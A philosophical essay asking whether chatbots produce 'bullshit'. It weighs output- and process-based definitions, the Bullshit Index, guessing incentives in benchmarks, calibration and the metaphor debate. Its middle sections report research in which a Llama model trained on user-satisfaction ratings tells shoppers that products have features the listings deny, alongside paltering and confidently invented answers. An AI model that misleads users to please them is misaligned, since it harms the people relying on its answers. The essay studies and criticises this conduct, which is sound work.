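*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defends the opposite view of meaning, which raises a different problem for output-based accounts. When Claude prints "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the result has the shape of an English sentence. The paper argues that this shape is neither necessary nor sufficient for being an English sentence, which depends on the mechanisms that selected and produced the words. If so, Cohen goes too far in calling the process behind a text "immaterial" to whether it is bullshit, because without knowing anything about the process, one couldn't even say that the pond story was in English. This is less of a problem for the restated definition,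 which requires only that people can reasonably read the text as an answer.

Cohen wants bullshit to be a feature of the text, and the restatement gives that up. He worries that good poetry may be unclarifiable and so count as bullshit. He refuses to excuse it on the grounds that its author presents it as poetry, because the same words would then be bullshit or not depending on what somebody intended. On the restated definition, as on Fisher's, the paragraph about the pond is bullshit when given as an answer but harmless when told as a story.

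It also covers some very simple devices. Suppose a faulty display at a railway station shows every train as on time. Passengers reasonably take this as an answer, but the empty platform makes clear that it is a poor one. Few would say that the display was bullshitting them. One could exclude the display by requiring that something composed the text in reply to a question, but that requirement concerns how the text came to exist.

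A lucky guess, however, isn't bullshit under the restated definition. If a model picks Kalai's birthday at random and happens to be right, the user has the date she wanted. Cohen would agree, since he holds that a true statement can't be bullshit in his sense. But the user has no reason to trust the model's next answer, and she would have had some reason if it had looked the date up. Unlike Frankfurt's account, the restated definition doesn't distinguish between guessing the date and looking it up.

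### Honest mistakes and useless remarks

Suppose two clerks at a station each tell a traveller that the last train leaves at 11.40, when it leaves at 10.40. One has misread the timetable. The other couldn't be bothered to look and made up a time. Neither answer helps the traveller, so by Wyatt's definition both are bullshit. But most people would say the clerk who misread the timetable made a mistake. Nothing in the answers themselves distinguishes the two cases.

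Under Cova's definition, some mistakes aren't bullshit. If a historian misdates a letter and only another specialist could tell, a minimally competent inquirer would find nothing wrong. The clerk's mistake does count as bullshit, because the inquirer could check the timetable on the wall. The definition therefore classifies errors by how easy they are to discover, which isn't what separates mistakes from bullshit. The same inquirer could easily expose an invented article in a well-indexed journal but might miss an invented detail that sounds as if it came from a reliable biography.

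Useless remarks are a bigger problem for Wyatt than for Cova. Suppose someone at a meeting sincerely suggests a solution that her colleagues tried last week. Her suggestion furthers none of their aims, so it is bullshit on Wyatt's definition, but probably not on Cova's, since it didn't seem interesting to anyone there. Wyatt's definition is even more awkward when a chatbot admits that it doesn't know somebody's birthday. The admission doesn't supply the date, but calling it bullshit would be perverse when the alternative is a made-up answer. Wyatt could reply that an admission of ignorance isn't offered as a contribution, or that it does help because it tells the user to look elsewhere.

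He could also accept that both clerks produced bullshit and say that only the one who made up a time was bullshitting, because making up times is a bullshit-conducive process and reading a timetable isn't. This separates the clerks, but only by how they arrived at their answers. Or he could use "bullshit" in the dictionary sense of "rubbish". Cohen agrees with Frankfurt that people use the word loosely for almost any intellectual fault. The pond story is bullshit in that sense, but so is every wrong answer, so a critic who means no more than this could just say that ChatGPT was wrong.

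Most people's objection to the reading list is that ChatGPT made it up. Wyatt includes fabrication among his bullshit-making features, and he first explains that the list is bullshit because it is "both inaccurate and completely fabricated". But whether a text is fabricated depends on how it was produced. An output-based account doesn't need a bullshitter, but it needs part of a process-based account to separate bullshit from honest error. The obvious part to use is Fisher's question of whether any available information constrained the answer, since that question applies even if the chatbot asserted nothing.

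A user often can't answer that question from the reply alone. Suppose some other politician really had fallen into a pond at a garden party in 1992, and ChatGPT had attached the story to Major. ChatGPT's mistake would then be closer to misreading a timetable than to making up a time, but Fisher might have received the same paragraph.

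## Do measurements show that chatbots are indifferent to truth?

A reader can't tell from a single reply whether any information constrained it. Researchers can learn more by asking a model thousands of questions, varying what they tell it and checking whether its answers change. One group has tried to quantify indifference to truth.

### The Bullshit Index

Kaiqu Liang and five colleagues at Princeton and Berkeley introduced the Bullshit Index in *Machine Bullshit*. It compares the probability a model assigns to a statement being true with whether its answer to the user presents the statement as true. The index is near 0 if the answers closely follow the probabilities and near 1 if the two are unrelated.

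Let *p* be the model's belief, a number between 0 and 1, and let *y* be its claim, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Then

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, written for the case where one variable can only be 0 or 1.

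Suppose customers ask a shop's chatbot whether each of four televisions has a certain feature, and its beliefs that they do are 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.316. If it says yes to the first two and no to the others, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so r = 0.6 / 0.316 × 0.5 = 0.95, and the index is 0.05. Other patterns of answers give other scores:

| Answers, from the likeliest television to the least likely | r | Index |
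|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no, no | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| no, no, yes, yes | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| yes, yes, no, yes | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes, yes | undefined | undefined |

The chatbot that reverses its beliefs gets the same low score as the honest one. This agrees with Frankfurt, who thought that liars respond to the truth in their own way, and the sign of r still distinguishes them. The salesman in the last row, who says yes whatever the facts, is a very clear case of a bullshitter, but the formula can't score him because he never says no, so μ₀ doesn't exist. The formula also has no obvious place for an answer like "The listing doesn't say."

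To measure belief, the researchers asked the model a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of each answer. To measure the claim, they had another language model classify whether the reply to the customer described the feature as present, absent or uncertain.

### Training a shop assistant to please

The main experiment uses 1,200 imaginary shopping conversations. A customer sees the prices of three products and asks the chatbot which of them has a feature he needs. The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product, so that its listing showed the feature as present, showed it as absent or left it out. They tested two small open models made by Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training them on ratings of how satisfied users were. For Llama-3-8b, the share of replies that described the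 feature as present changed as follows:

| What the listing showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

In one conversation, the customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button. Before the training, the model said that two of the microwaves had one and that the listing for the cheapest was unclear. After the training, it said that all three had one and recommended the cheapest.

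The training raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), and evaluators gave their top rating to more than 80% of the later replies. The model's beliefs, which were measured separately, did not deteriorate as much. According to the paper's project page, the model doesn't become confused about the truth but "becomes uncommitted to reporting it".

These results don't fit the claim that a language model has no regard for truth at all. If Llama-3-8b has no attitudes, it had none before the training either, yet its replies followed the listings much more closely then. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Even after the training, the model said a feature was present less often when it was absent than when it was present. So whatever the index measures comes in degrees and depends on training, unlike a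 mere absence of attitudes.

Fisher's notion of mindless bullshitting fits the experiment better. When the listing didn't mention the feature, the model had no way to confirm that the product had it. After training, it still told the customer that the product had the feature in more than four out of five such cases. We can see this from the table without deciding whether the model believes anything.

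The experiment shows what rewarding immediate satisfaction can do, but companies don't train chatbots in quite this way. Liang and his colleagues report that they drastically reduced the problem by simulating the outcome of a conversation before anyone rated it, so that a customer who ended up with the wrong microwave would no longer look satisfied. Developers of commercial chatbots also train them to be correct, and Gunkel and Coghlan think that such models appear to track the truth. The experiment used two small Llama models, so it can't show how far this training succeeds.

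### Counting kinds of bullshit

*Machine Bullshit* also counts four kinds of defective text. *Empty rhetoric* is fluent language with no substance, such as praise for the striking colour of a used car whose engine misfires. *Paltering* is misleading people with true statements, such as by mentioning an investment fund's strong returns but not its high risks. *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, and *unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence. OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each reply contained them.

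In the shopping conversations, training on ratings increased paltering by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller, between about 4% and 10%, on a set of political questions and on BullshitEval, a collection of 2,400 scenarios in which a model plays one of 100 kinds of assistant. Paltering also became more harmful. Before training, it lowered the measured value of the customer's decision by 0.49 on average, holding the other three defects fixed. After training, it lowered that value by 0.89, more than an unverified claim did.

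The researchers also told several models to reason step by step before answering, which made empty rhetoric and paltering more common. In GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, they rose by 20.9% and 11.5% respectively. Such reasoning might look like the assessment that Fisher wants, but a model can evidently use it to make its answer more persuasive.

These counts fit the output-based accounts of bullshit, since the AI judge assesses only the text. They also share a difficulty with those accounts, because readers disagree about which texts are bullshit. When 1,200 people judged a sample of replies, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The AI judge matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the people agreed.

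Weasel words are the least reliable category. The judge's instructions give "might" and "could" as typical examples, but a careful writer needs those words when the evidence is weak. On one set of questions about conspiracy theories, 91% of GPT-4o-mini's replies contained weasel words. Some of that may have been evasion and some appropriate caution, so a model that became more honest about its uncertainty could get a worse score.

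### What the index presupposes

Bergstrom and Ogbunu had argued that the bullshit lies in what a chatbot's designers intended, because the chatbot itself has no beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* rejects this and treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit "in Frankfurt's full sense". It counts a system's priorities as its effective intention and its internal representation of reality as its effective belief.

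If chatbots have beliefs, the index comes close to the newer test that Stokke and Fallis explored, under which people bullshit when their reasons for saying something don't depend on whether they believe it. But a philosopher who thinks that chatbots have no beliefs can describe the "belief" as the model's output when a researcher gives it a multiple-choice question, and the "claim" as its output when a customer asks for advice. A high index then shows only that the two outputs don't match.

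Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore can't use the index in their argument for the case where ChatGPT has no attitudes. In that case ChatGPT has no beliefs for its claims to follow or ignore, so no score would confirm or refute its indifference. The index could help them in the other case, where ChatGPT does have intentions and they have to infer its indifference from its design. They could then cite a figure for a particular model instead of making a general claim about what designers wanted, but they would also have to accept that some models are much less indifferent than others.

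Some high scores are weak evidence of indifference to truth, even if models have beliefs. On BullshitEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. (The table gives the correlation behind the first score as −0.48, which would make the index 0.52. This is probably a misprint for −0.048, which would give 0.952.) These scores cover only scenarios in which the prompt contains bad news about a product, such as a fund's high risks, and the "claim" is whether the reply discloses it. A model that has just read the bad news will probably rate it as true for every product. If its beliefs hardly vary, there is little variation for its disclosures to track. Even a scrupulous model that believed all the bad news and disclosed nearly all of it could score close to 1.

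### Guessing for marks

Models also produce falsehoods because most tests reward guessing, whether or not the guess pleases anyone. Nine of the ten well-known tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in their 2025 preprint gave no credit for "I don't know".

Kalai and his co-authors propose to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the examiner chooses. A model that has probability p of being right can expect

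p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is more than 0 only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. Under ordinary marking it can expect 0.6 points, so it should guess.

The marking scheme strongly affects which model ranks highest. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) rescored published results for eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered nearly every question. It got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and came second on accuracy. With a penalty of one point per mistake, it fell to sixth, below a small model that had declined three-quarters of the questions. All eight models scored below zero, the score a program would get by always abstaining.

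This evidence is about guessing, which is different from indifference to truth. Under ordinary marking, the best guess is the answer most likely to be true, so a model trained to do well has to be sensitive to which answer that is. But it has no incentive to distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, or to leave a question blank rather than risk a mistake. Trivia contestants are in the same position, and Easwaran doesn't count their guesses as bullshit. Guessing becomes a problem when the model does it in a conversation with someone who thinks it knows the answer.

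So *The Polite Liar* goes too far in describing the training of chatbots as a landscape "where truth carries no gradient". That description fits the shop assistant's training, at least where customers couldn't check what it told them. But a test that gives a point for each correct answer does reward truth, if crudely. With either kind of reward, the trained model might or might not assess an answer before printing it, which is what matters for mindless bullshitting.

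### Knowing when it is guessing

A model that can't distinguish a guess from a well-supported answer could hardly hold back its guesses. Researchers test whether models can make this distinction by measuring calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after later training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites 2022 research that found larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers.

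Other evidence comes from inside the models. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answer is accurate. In the experiment by Marks and Tegmark that Williams and Bayne discuss, altering this kind of activity changed which statements the models treated as true. These results are evidence that something in a language model corresponds to the difference between true and false. They are weaker evidence of regard for truth, because a model may represent the difference and still output the falsehood, as the trained shop assistant seems to have done.

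Even a well-calibrated model can make things up. Suppose a model has no information about Kalai's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Its probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but if it answers with a date picked at random, it will nearly always be wrong. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues implies that a well-calibrated model must make some errors of this kind, but they don't conclude that every chatbot must make things up. A program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors. It wouldn't be mindlessly bullshitting either, although nobody would say it cares about truth.

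A model's internal confidence can be accurate even if its replies don't show the user how confident it is. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that is 70% confident in each of its answers to fifty trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right, but words every reply as "The answer is X." A user who trusts that wording will be wrong 30% of the time.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing assessment before output in the 2026 version of the research, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and then added a check. The model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system released the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The check reduced the number of both wrong and right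 answers from all four models.

A system with this check seems to escape the charge of mindless bullshitting, since the result decides whether the system gives an answer. The check would probably have stopped the model that gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday. But it only compares the model's answers with each other, so it misses mistakes that the model makes consistently. Fisher doesn't require a good method of assessment, but a critic could doubt whether agreement between two guesses counts as information about the answer at all. Agreement is at least some evidence, because a model tends to repeat a fact it has learned from many texts, while invented details vary. The experiment also suggests that the four models don't always apply such a check by themselves, since otherwise adding one would have changed little.

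### Newer models

Some recent models do abstain more. Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer, so it makes far fewer errors but also scores slightly lower on accuracy. When the researchers stated the marking scheme in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate model. Apparently it had been withholding guesses that it could make when the rules favoured them, which is hard to reconcile with indifference to whether an answer is right.

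*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a larger change over two years. Its main task was to match anonymous pieces of writing to labels describing who wrote them. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 25% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol, from 2026, was right 63% of the time with an average confidence of 64%. GPT-4o never declined the task, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, sometimes with the explanation that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous sample. But 12 of those 15 refusals came when the task had an institutional framing, so the model may have been responding partly to the framing and not just to how much the writing revealed. DeepSeek V4, another recent model, never declined and was among the most confident, though it had the lowest accuracy when the samples came without context.

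Error rates vary just as much by task. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of advice about stroke care, OpenAI's o3 gave nine replies containing invented information in October 2025, and GPT-5 gave two. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 gave none, though two other new models gave two each. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found much less progress in programming. Models sometimes tell programmers to install software packages that don't exist, and in five models tested in 2026, invented names made up between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned. The lowest rate in a comparable study of 2024 models was 3.59%. Neither test gives a general rate of factual error for the chatbots of autumn 2026.

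A falling error rate is weak evidence about either charge. A model can become more accurate by memorising more facts, with no change in how it handles the facts it lacks, so its remaining errors may still be mindless bullshitting. The changes in abstention are stronger evidence because they concern what a model does when it lacks the information. They suggest that "Chatbots have no regard for truth" was never true of language models in general, and that it describes GPT-5.6 Sol less well than GPT-4o.

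### What the numbers leave open

All these studies start by treating a reply as a claim. A person or program reads "All three options have the quick-start button" and records that the model claimed the feature was present. This requires only that the sentence have content researchers can compare with the facts, so it can be done even if the sentence has no assertoric force.

A speaker can score high on the Bullshit Index without asserting anything. If an actor plays a shop assistant, a researcher could ask him between scenes which of the appliances on stage really work, and then compare his beliefs with his lines. His index would probably be close to 1, since his lines follow the script whatever he believes. But he isn't bullshitting anyone, because he isn't asserting anything. Accuracy doesn't require assertion either. A good thermometer's readings follow the temperature almost perfectly,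 but the thermometer doesn't assert anything.

The measurements can still bear on some of the reasons for denying that chatbots assert. If the reason is that chatbots have no beliefs, then internal states that track truth and influence a chatbot's answers are evidence against it. But on a theory like Bach and Harnish's, a speaker must also intend the hearer to believe her, and a calibration curve doesn't show this intention. Training that penalises errors makes it more plausible that a chatbot's answers have the function of being accurate, which Butlin and Viebahn already grant for some models. But on their view a penalty for wrong answers, like pressing the complaints button on the thermometer in their example, wouldn't count as a sanction, because a lower score need not be bad for the model.

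Mallory could accept all of these figures. On his view, a researcher who marks ChatGPT's answer wrong is playing the same game of make-believe as the user who asked the question, and the error rate shows how far to rely on ChatGPT as a prop in that game.

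## Is the charge true only in pretence or as a metaphor?

Someone who thinks that chatbots say nothing can still call them bullshitters, as long as she doesn't mean it literally. She might mean that ChatGPT comes across as a bullshitter in the game of make-believe that Mallory describes, or she might be speaking metaphorically, like someone who calls a car thirsty. Hicks, Humphries and Slater mean the charge literally. In a passage that PsyPost quotes, they reject "hallucination" as "the wrong metaphor" and say flatly that the machines are bullshitting. If their literal claim fails, one of the weaker claims might still be true.

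### Bullshit within the make-believe

Mallory holds that something is fictional if the players of a game are supposed to imagine it. When ChatGPT printed its story about the pond, a player was supposed to imagine that somebody had told her about John Major's fall. That somebody is a character, whom Mallory distinguishes from the software. For example, DOCTOR was the therapist that users of the program ELIZA imagined. So the question is whether the character who told the story was bullshitting.

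The text doesn't settle this. A liar, a bluffer, or an honest person who had mixed Major up with someone else could have told the story in those words. Fiction leaves many such things open. The Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, don't settle whether Holmes's grandmother could swim. If anything, the details about the garden party and the photographers give a player reason to imagine a well-informed speaker.

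Stokke's four conditions for bullshitting would require the user to imagine a lot: a character who is indifferent both to the truth and to what she believes, who means to hide that he is bullshitting, and who isn't lying. The concealment is especially awkward because Mallory holds that when people imagine something in a game, they also imagine that they know it. A user who imagines that the character is hiding his bullshit from her therefore also imagines that she knows he is bullshitting. A critic rereading the transcript might imagine this, but a user who trusts the answer is imagining an honest informant.

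Facts about the real machine might settle what the text leaves open. In Mallory's example, Holmes lived near Regent's Park whether or not Conan Doyle wrote that he did, because Baker Street is near Regent's Park. Similarly, if ChatGPT predicted its answer word by word with nothing to check it, perhaps players should imagine that the character didn't check his facts either. But only some facts about a prop carry over into the fiction. If the actor playing Brutus uses a ripe banana as a dagger, the audience isn't supposed to imagine that the dagger is ripe. So something has to determine which facts about the software carry over.

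A critic could propose a rule that we imagine the character has checked his answer if and only if some available information constrained the machine's output. The rule borrows Fisher's test for mindless bullshitting. By this rule, the character who told the pond story was bullshitting. He would be honest if the chatbot had searched for the incident, found no record of it and reported that. The rule could also allow for degrees. In *Machine Bullshit*, a model's answers to shoppers followed the product listings less closely after training, so a player could imagine a shop assistant who had become more careless.

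With this rule, we learn something about the real machine from the pretence, much as a hearer learns where Crotone is from talk of the Italian boot. But all the information comes through the rule, and the critic can apply it only if she already knows whether anything constrained the answer. Imagining a bullshitter therefore teaches her nothing new, though it may help her explain the machine to someone else.

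Other characters are possible too, such as an honest friend who misremembers or a man talking in his sleep. The friend would probably give the same wrong birthday every time, whereas the model that Kalai and colleagues questioned gave three different dates. A bluffer might do that, but so might the sleeper, who has no motive and isn't hiding anything. These answers are a reason to reject the friend, but they don't favour the bluffer over the sleeper.

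Suppose a user complains, "ChatGPT bullshitted me about John Major." On Mallory's view this is literally false, like other reports of what chatbots say, but it can still be informative. One way to explain this, which he takes from the philosophers Daniel Hoek and Stephen Yablo, is to remove the false assumption that the make-believe is real and keep whatever bears on the question under discussion. Applied to the complaint about Major, the method gives different results for different questions:

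- If people want to know what happened at the garden party, they learn not to rely on ChatGPT's story.
- If they want to know how ChatGPT arrived at the story, they learn that nothing checked it.
- If they want to know who is to blame, they learn nothing, because the only culprit was an imaginary character.

A charge that is true only in pretence can therefore warn people about a chatbot, but it can't accuse anyone.

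The pretence view also fits some of the worst cases badly. Mallory accepts that someone who argues with a Twitter bot she believes is human isn't playing a game. Her exchange has no fictional bullshitter and, on his view, no literal one either. Yet she is more likely than a knowing player to be taken in by a made-up answer. A critic could later play the game with a transcript of the argument, but the bullshitting would happen in the critic's game and not in the exchange that misled her.

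### Three ways for a metaphor to fail

A metaphor doesn't require the user to pretend anything or the chatbot's output to have meaning. But in a 2024 preprint, Pantsar and Fabry deny that chatbots bullshit even metaphorically. They rely on conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. On this theory, a metaphor matches things in one domain, the source, with things in another, the target, and succeeds if understanding the source helps people understand the target. Someone who says "I'm a little rusty today" uses machines as a source for talking about the mind.

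Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

- The source may be too unlike the target. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that meeting a snake can be fatal.
- There may be no known way to match the two. Mathematics may have something in common with poetry, but Pantsar and Fabry know of no good account of what corresponds to what.
- The source may itself be unclear. "Life is hell" isn't much help, because religions describe hell very differently and most people understand life better than they understand hell.

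They argue that "hallucination" fails in all three ways and "confabulation" in two. They reject "soft bullshit" only because the source is too unlike the target. First, Hicks, Humphries and Slater describe ChatGPT as "engaged in the business" of producing utterances, but a chatbot isn't engaged in anything in the way a person is. Second, the definition of soft bullshit refers to the speaker's agenda, which ChatGPT doesn't have.

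The point about the agenda is weak. The definition requires that the speaker *not* intend to mislead anyone about an agenda, and something with no agenda can meet that requirement, just as a man with no criminal record can fill in a form without intending to hide one.

The point about engagement is a good objection to the literal charge, and close to Fisher's own. It is less convincing as an objection to a metaphor, since we can call a mind rusty even though minds don't rust. The difference between snakes and worms matters because anyone who meets a snake needs to know that it might kill her. Likewise, whether it matters that chatbots aren't engaged in anything depends on what their users need to know. Comparing a chatbot to a bluffer helps a user who needs to know that a fluent, detailed answer may be unfounded. But if she wants to know how to get better answers, the comparison may mislead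 her into trying to shame the chatbot, since that sometimes works on a bluffer.

Pantsar and Fabry accuse Hicks, Humphries and Slater of changing the subject twice when they defend the charge of hard bullshit. The first change is the appeal to Dennett's intentional stance. The definition requires an intention to mislead, but the stance shows at most that it is useful to *describe* ChatGPT as having one. This objection is right about the literal charge, but it seems backwards if the charge is a metaphor, because such a metaphor does little more than describe a thing as if it had intentions.

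The argument also shifts from ChatGPT's output to its developers' intentions. Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that the developers designed ChatGPT to deceive users about the purpose of its answers. Even if the developers had done so, the metaphor was supposed to describe the chatbot's false answers, not the developers' attitudes.

Oddly, Pantsar and Fabry make little use of the third kind of failure, though philosophers disagree about whether bullshit requires an assertion, concealment or even a speaker. They raise it only when answering the objection that the metaphor draws on everyday ideas, not philosophers' definitions. They reply that people understand everyday words such as "pain" and "lying" differently, and probably "bullshitting" too. One reader who sees "ChatGPT is bullshit" might therefore conclude that nothing checks its answers, while another might conclude that OpenAI is trying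 to con her.

Pantsar and Fabry end by asking defenders of these metaphors to justify them, and asking what would be lost without them. They suggest that software engineers' word "issue" is more accurate than "error", because a system that works by detecting patterns can be expected to give some false answers even when it has no bugs. But "issue" covers nearly anything that can go wrong with software. Pantsar and Fabry's usual word, "mistake", also comes from human life, and it suggests that someone was trying to get the answer right. Neither word distinguishes the station clerk who misread the timetable from the one who made up a time, but the longer description "the answer was false, and nothing had checked it" does.

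### Does it help to call it bullshit?

Even a poor metaphor could be a useful warning. Bergstrom and Ogbunu wrote in Undark that the language people use for AI shapes how they use it and how they see its errors. Hicks, Humphries and Slater agree. In passages of their paper in PsyPost, they say that the word "hallucination" points engineers to the wrong fix, feeds hype about chatbots and could alarm the public unnecessarily, but they describe "bullshit" as good science communication.

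In Live Science's *ChatGPT isn’t 'hallucinating'*, a reprint of their Scientific American article, they worry that "hallucinating" makes chatbots seem human, much as "self-driving" has lulled some people into a false sense of security about their cars. They think "bullshit machine" reduces this risk, which matters partly because people who see a chatbot as an agent may blame it instead of its users and programmers. In Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics*, Hicks said he hoped the word "bullshit" might put students off using the technology.

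These guesses are reasonable, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater give no measurements to support them. The comparison with cars suggests that a flattering name can make people careless, but it doesn't show that a rude name makes them careful. Hicks reported seeing many more C and D marks among first- and second-year students, which he said was most likely because of AI. If he is right about the cause, the marks are evidence of how using chatbots affects students, but they don't show how students respond to being told that chatbots bullshit.

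There is even a little evidence against the claim about engineers. Kalai and colleagues use the word "hallucination", but they propose changing how tests are marked. The word doesn't seem to have led them to look for a fault in perception.

Pantsar and Fabry expect "bullshitting" to have the opposite effect on the public from the one Hicks and his co-authors hope for. Everyone knows that a thermostat doesn't literally want the room to be warmer, but people may be less sure about a chatbot. If they take "bullshitting" literally, they may credit the chatbot with intentions or even feelings, and trust it for advice on emotionally sensitive matters. This prediction is untested too. The two sides may also have different phrases in mind, since "bullshit machine" reminds readers that ChatGPT is a machine, while "bullshitter" suggests a person.

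Researchers could help settle the matter by giving several groups the same chatbot, describing its errors differently to each group, and recording how often people check its answers and whom they blame for false ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks and remedies, cites related psychological research on metaphors in social policy and on how attributing mental states to language models influences trust in them.

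### The dispute in universities

Routledge thinks that the word "bullshit" does harm in education and that the philosophy behind it is mistaken. In his journal article, he argues that the critique has implausible implications. One, which he discusses in Times Higher Education, is that everything ChatGPT prints is bullshit. But the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is "Juliet", which also makes the sentence true. A system that only predicts words can therefore track the truth indirectly, like the compass he compares it to.

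This is an easy example, because the title of the play appears so often in the training text. Kalai's birthday doesn't, and the model still produced a date. Routledge allows for such differences, saying that accuracy depends on the training data and later fine-tuning. His comparison also suggests that a chatbot that invents a birthday would be like a compass that points to a nearby magnet, and nobody would accuse the compass of bullshitting. But a hiker can learn to keep magnets away, whereas a user often can't tell which questions will produce invented answers.

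On education, Routledge worries that the talk of bullshit helps two groups whose policies on AI in universities he expects to fail. Those he calls "prohibitionists" ban AI from assessed work and try to catch offenders. "Diversionists" set tasks that AI can't yet do well, or go back to supervised exams. He prefers "critical inclusionists", who teach students how AI works and how to question its output. Some inclusionists also ask why students who have invested so much in their studies would rather not do their own work.

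Routledge's evidence in Times Higher Education is mostly about those policies. Nearly all the AI-written coursework in the University of Reading study went undetected, which is a good reason to doubt that universities can enforce a ban. He also cites a consensus among education researchers and psychological evidence on what motivates students. None of this shows that lecturers who hear ChatGPT called bullshit become more likely to ban it, or that their students learn less. In the journal article, he argues that the word is inconsistent with good teaching practice, but showing this would not be enough either, because a lecturer could use the word and still teach well.

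Some academics who use the word still favour allowing AI. Cao (2025), in *Don’t Be Sorry, Just Declare It*, applies Frankfurt's account to ChatGPT and calls it the "Master Bullshit Artist of Our Time", but also sets out principles for using it ethically in teaching. *Bullshit Universities* is closer to what Routledge fears. It argues that AI can't replace teachers, partly because teachers are role models, and proposes confining AI training to special study-skills units and spending money on smaller classes. Academics who use the word can therefore favour quite different policies, though two papers can't show which policy is more common.

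In place of "bullshit", Routledge proposes words for particular faults. "Botsplaining" is explanation that seems confident but has no basis, and "botlicking" is flattery that discourages critical thinking. The advantage is that "botsplaining" applies to the story about the pond but not to a well-grounded answer about the capital of France. But explaining, like asserting, is something speakers do, so someone who thinks chatbots assert nothing would have to treat "botsplaining" as pretence or metaphor too. Routledge says his words encourage critical engagement rather than fear, but this is as untested as the claims for "bullshit".

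Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, is concerned more with when to use the word than with replacing it. He thinks language models lack the aims and intentions of Frankfurt's bullshitters, and that other writers therefore conclude too quickly that the models bullshit. He says a critic should understand how a chatbot works and be able to recognise bullshit before calling bullshit on it. He also argues that if people benefit from using a chatbot and nobody is harmed, there may be no need to interfere.

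That is sensible advice about someone who chats with a program for company. It is harder to follow when people ask factual questions, because a user who gets a false answer often doesn't know it is false and may think she has benefited.

Calling bullshit on a person also presses him to defend or retract what he said. A chatbot may apologise and print another answer, which could be just as baseless. The charge is better made to people who might act on the answer, such as a student about to copy it into an essay, and to the company that runs the chatbot.
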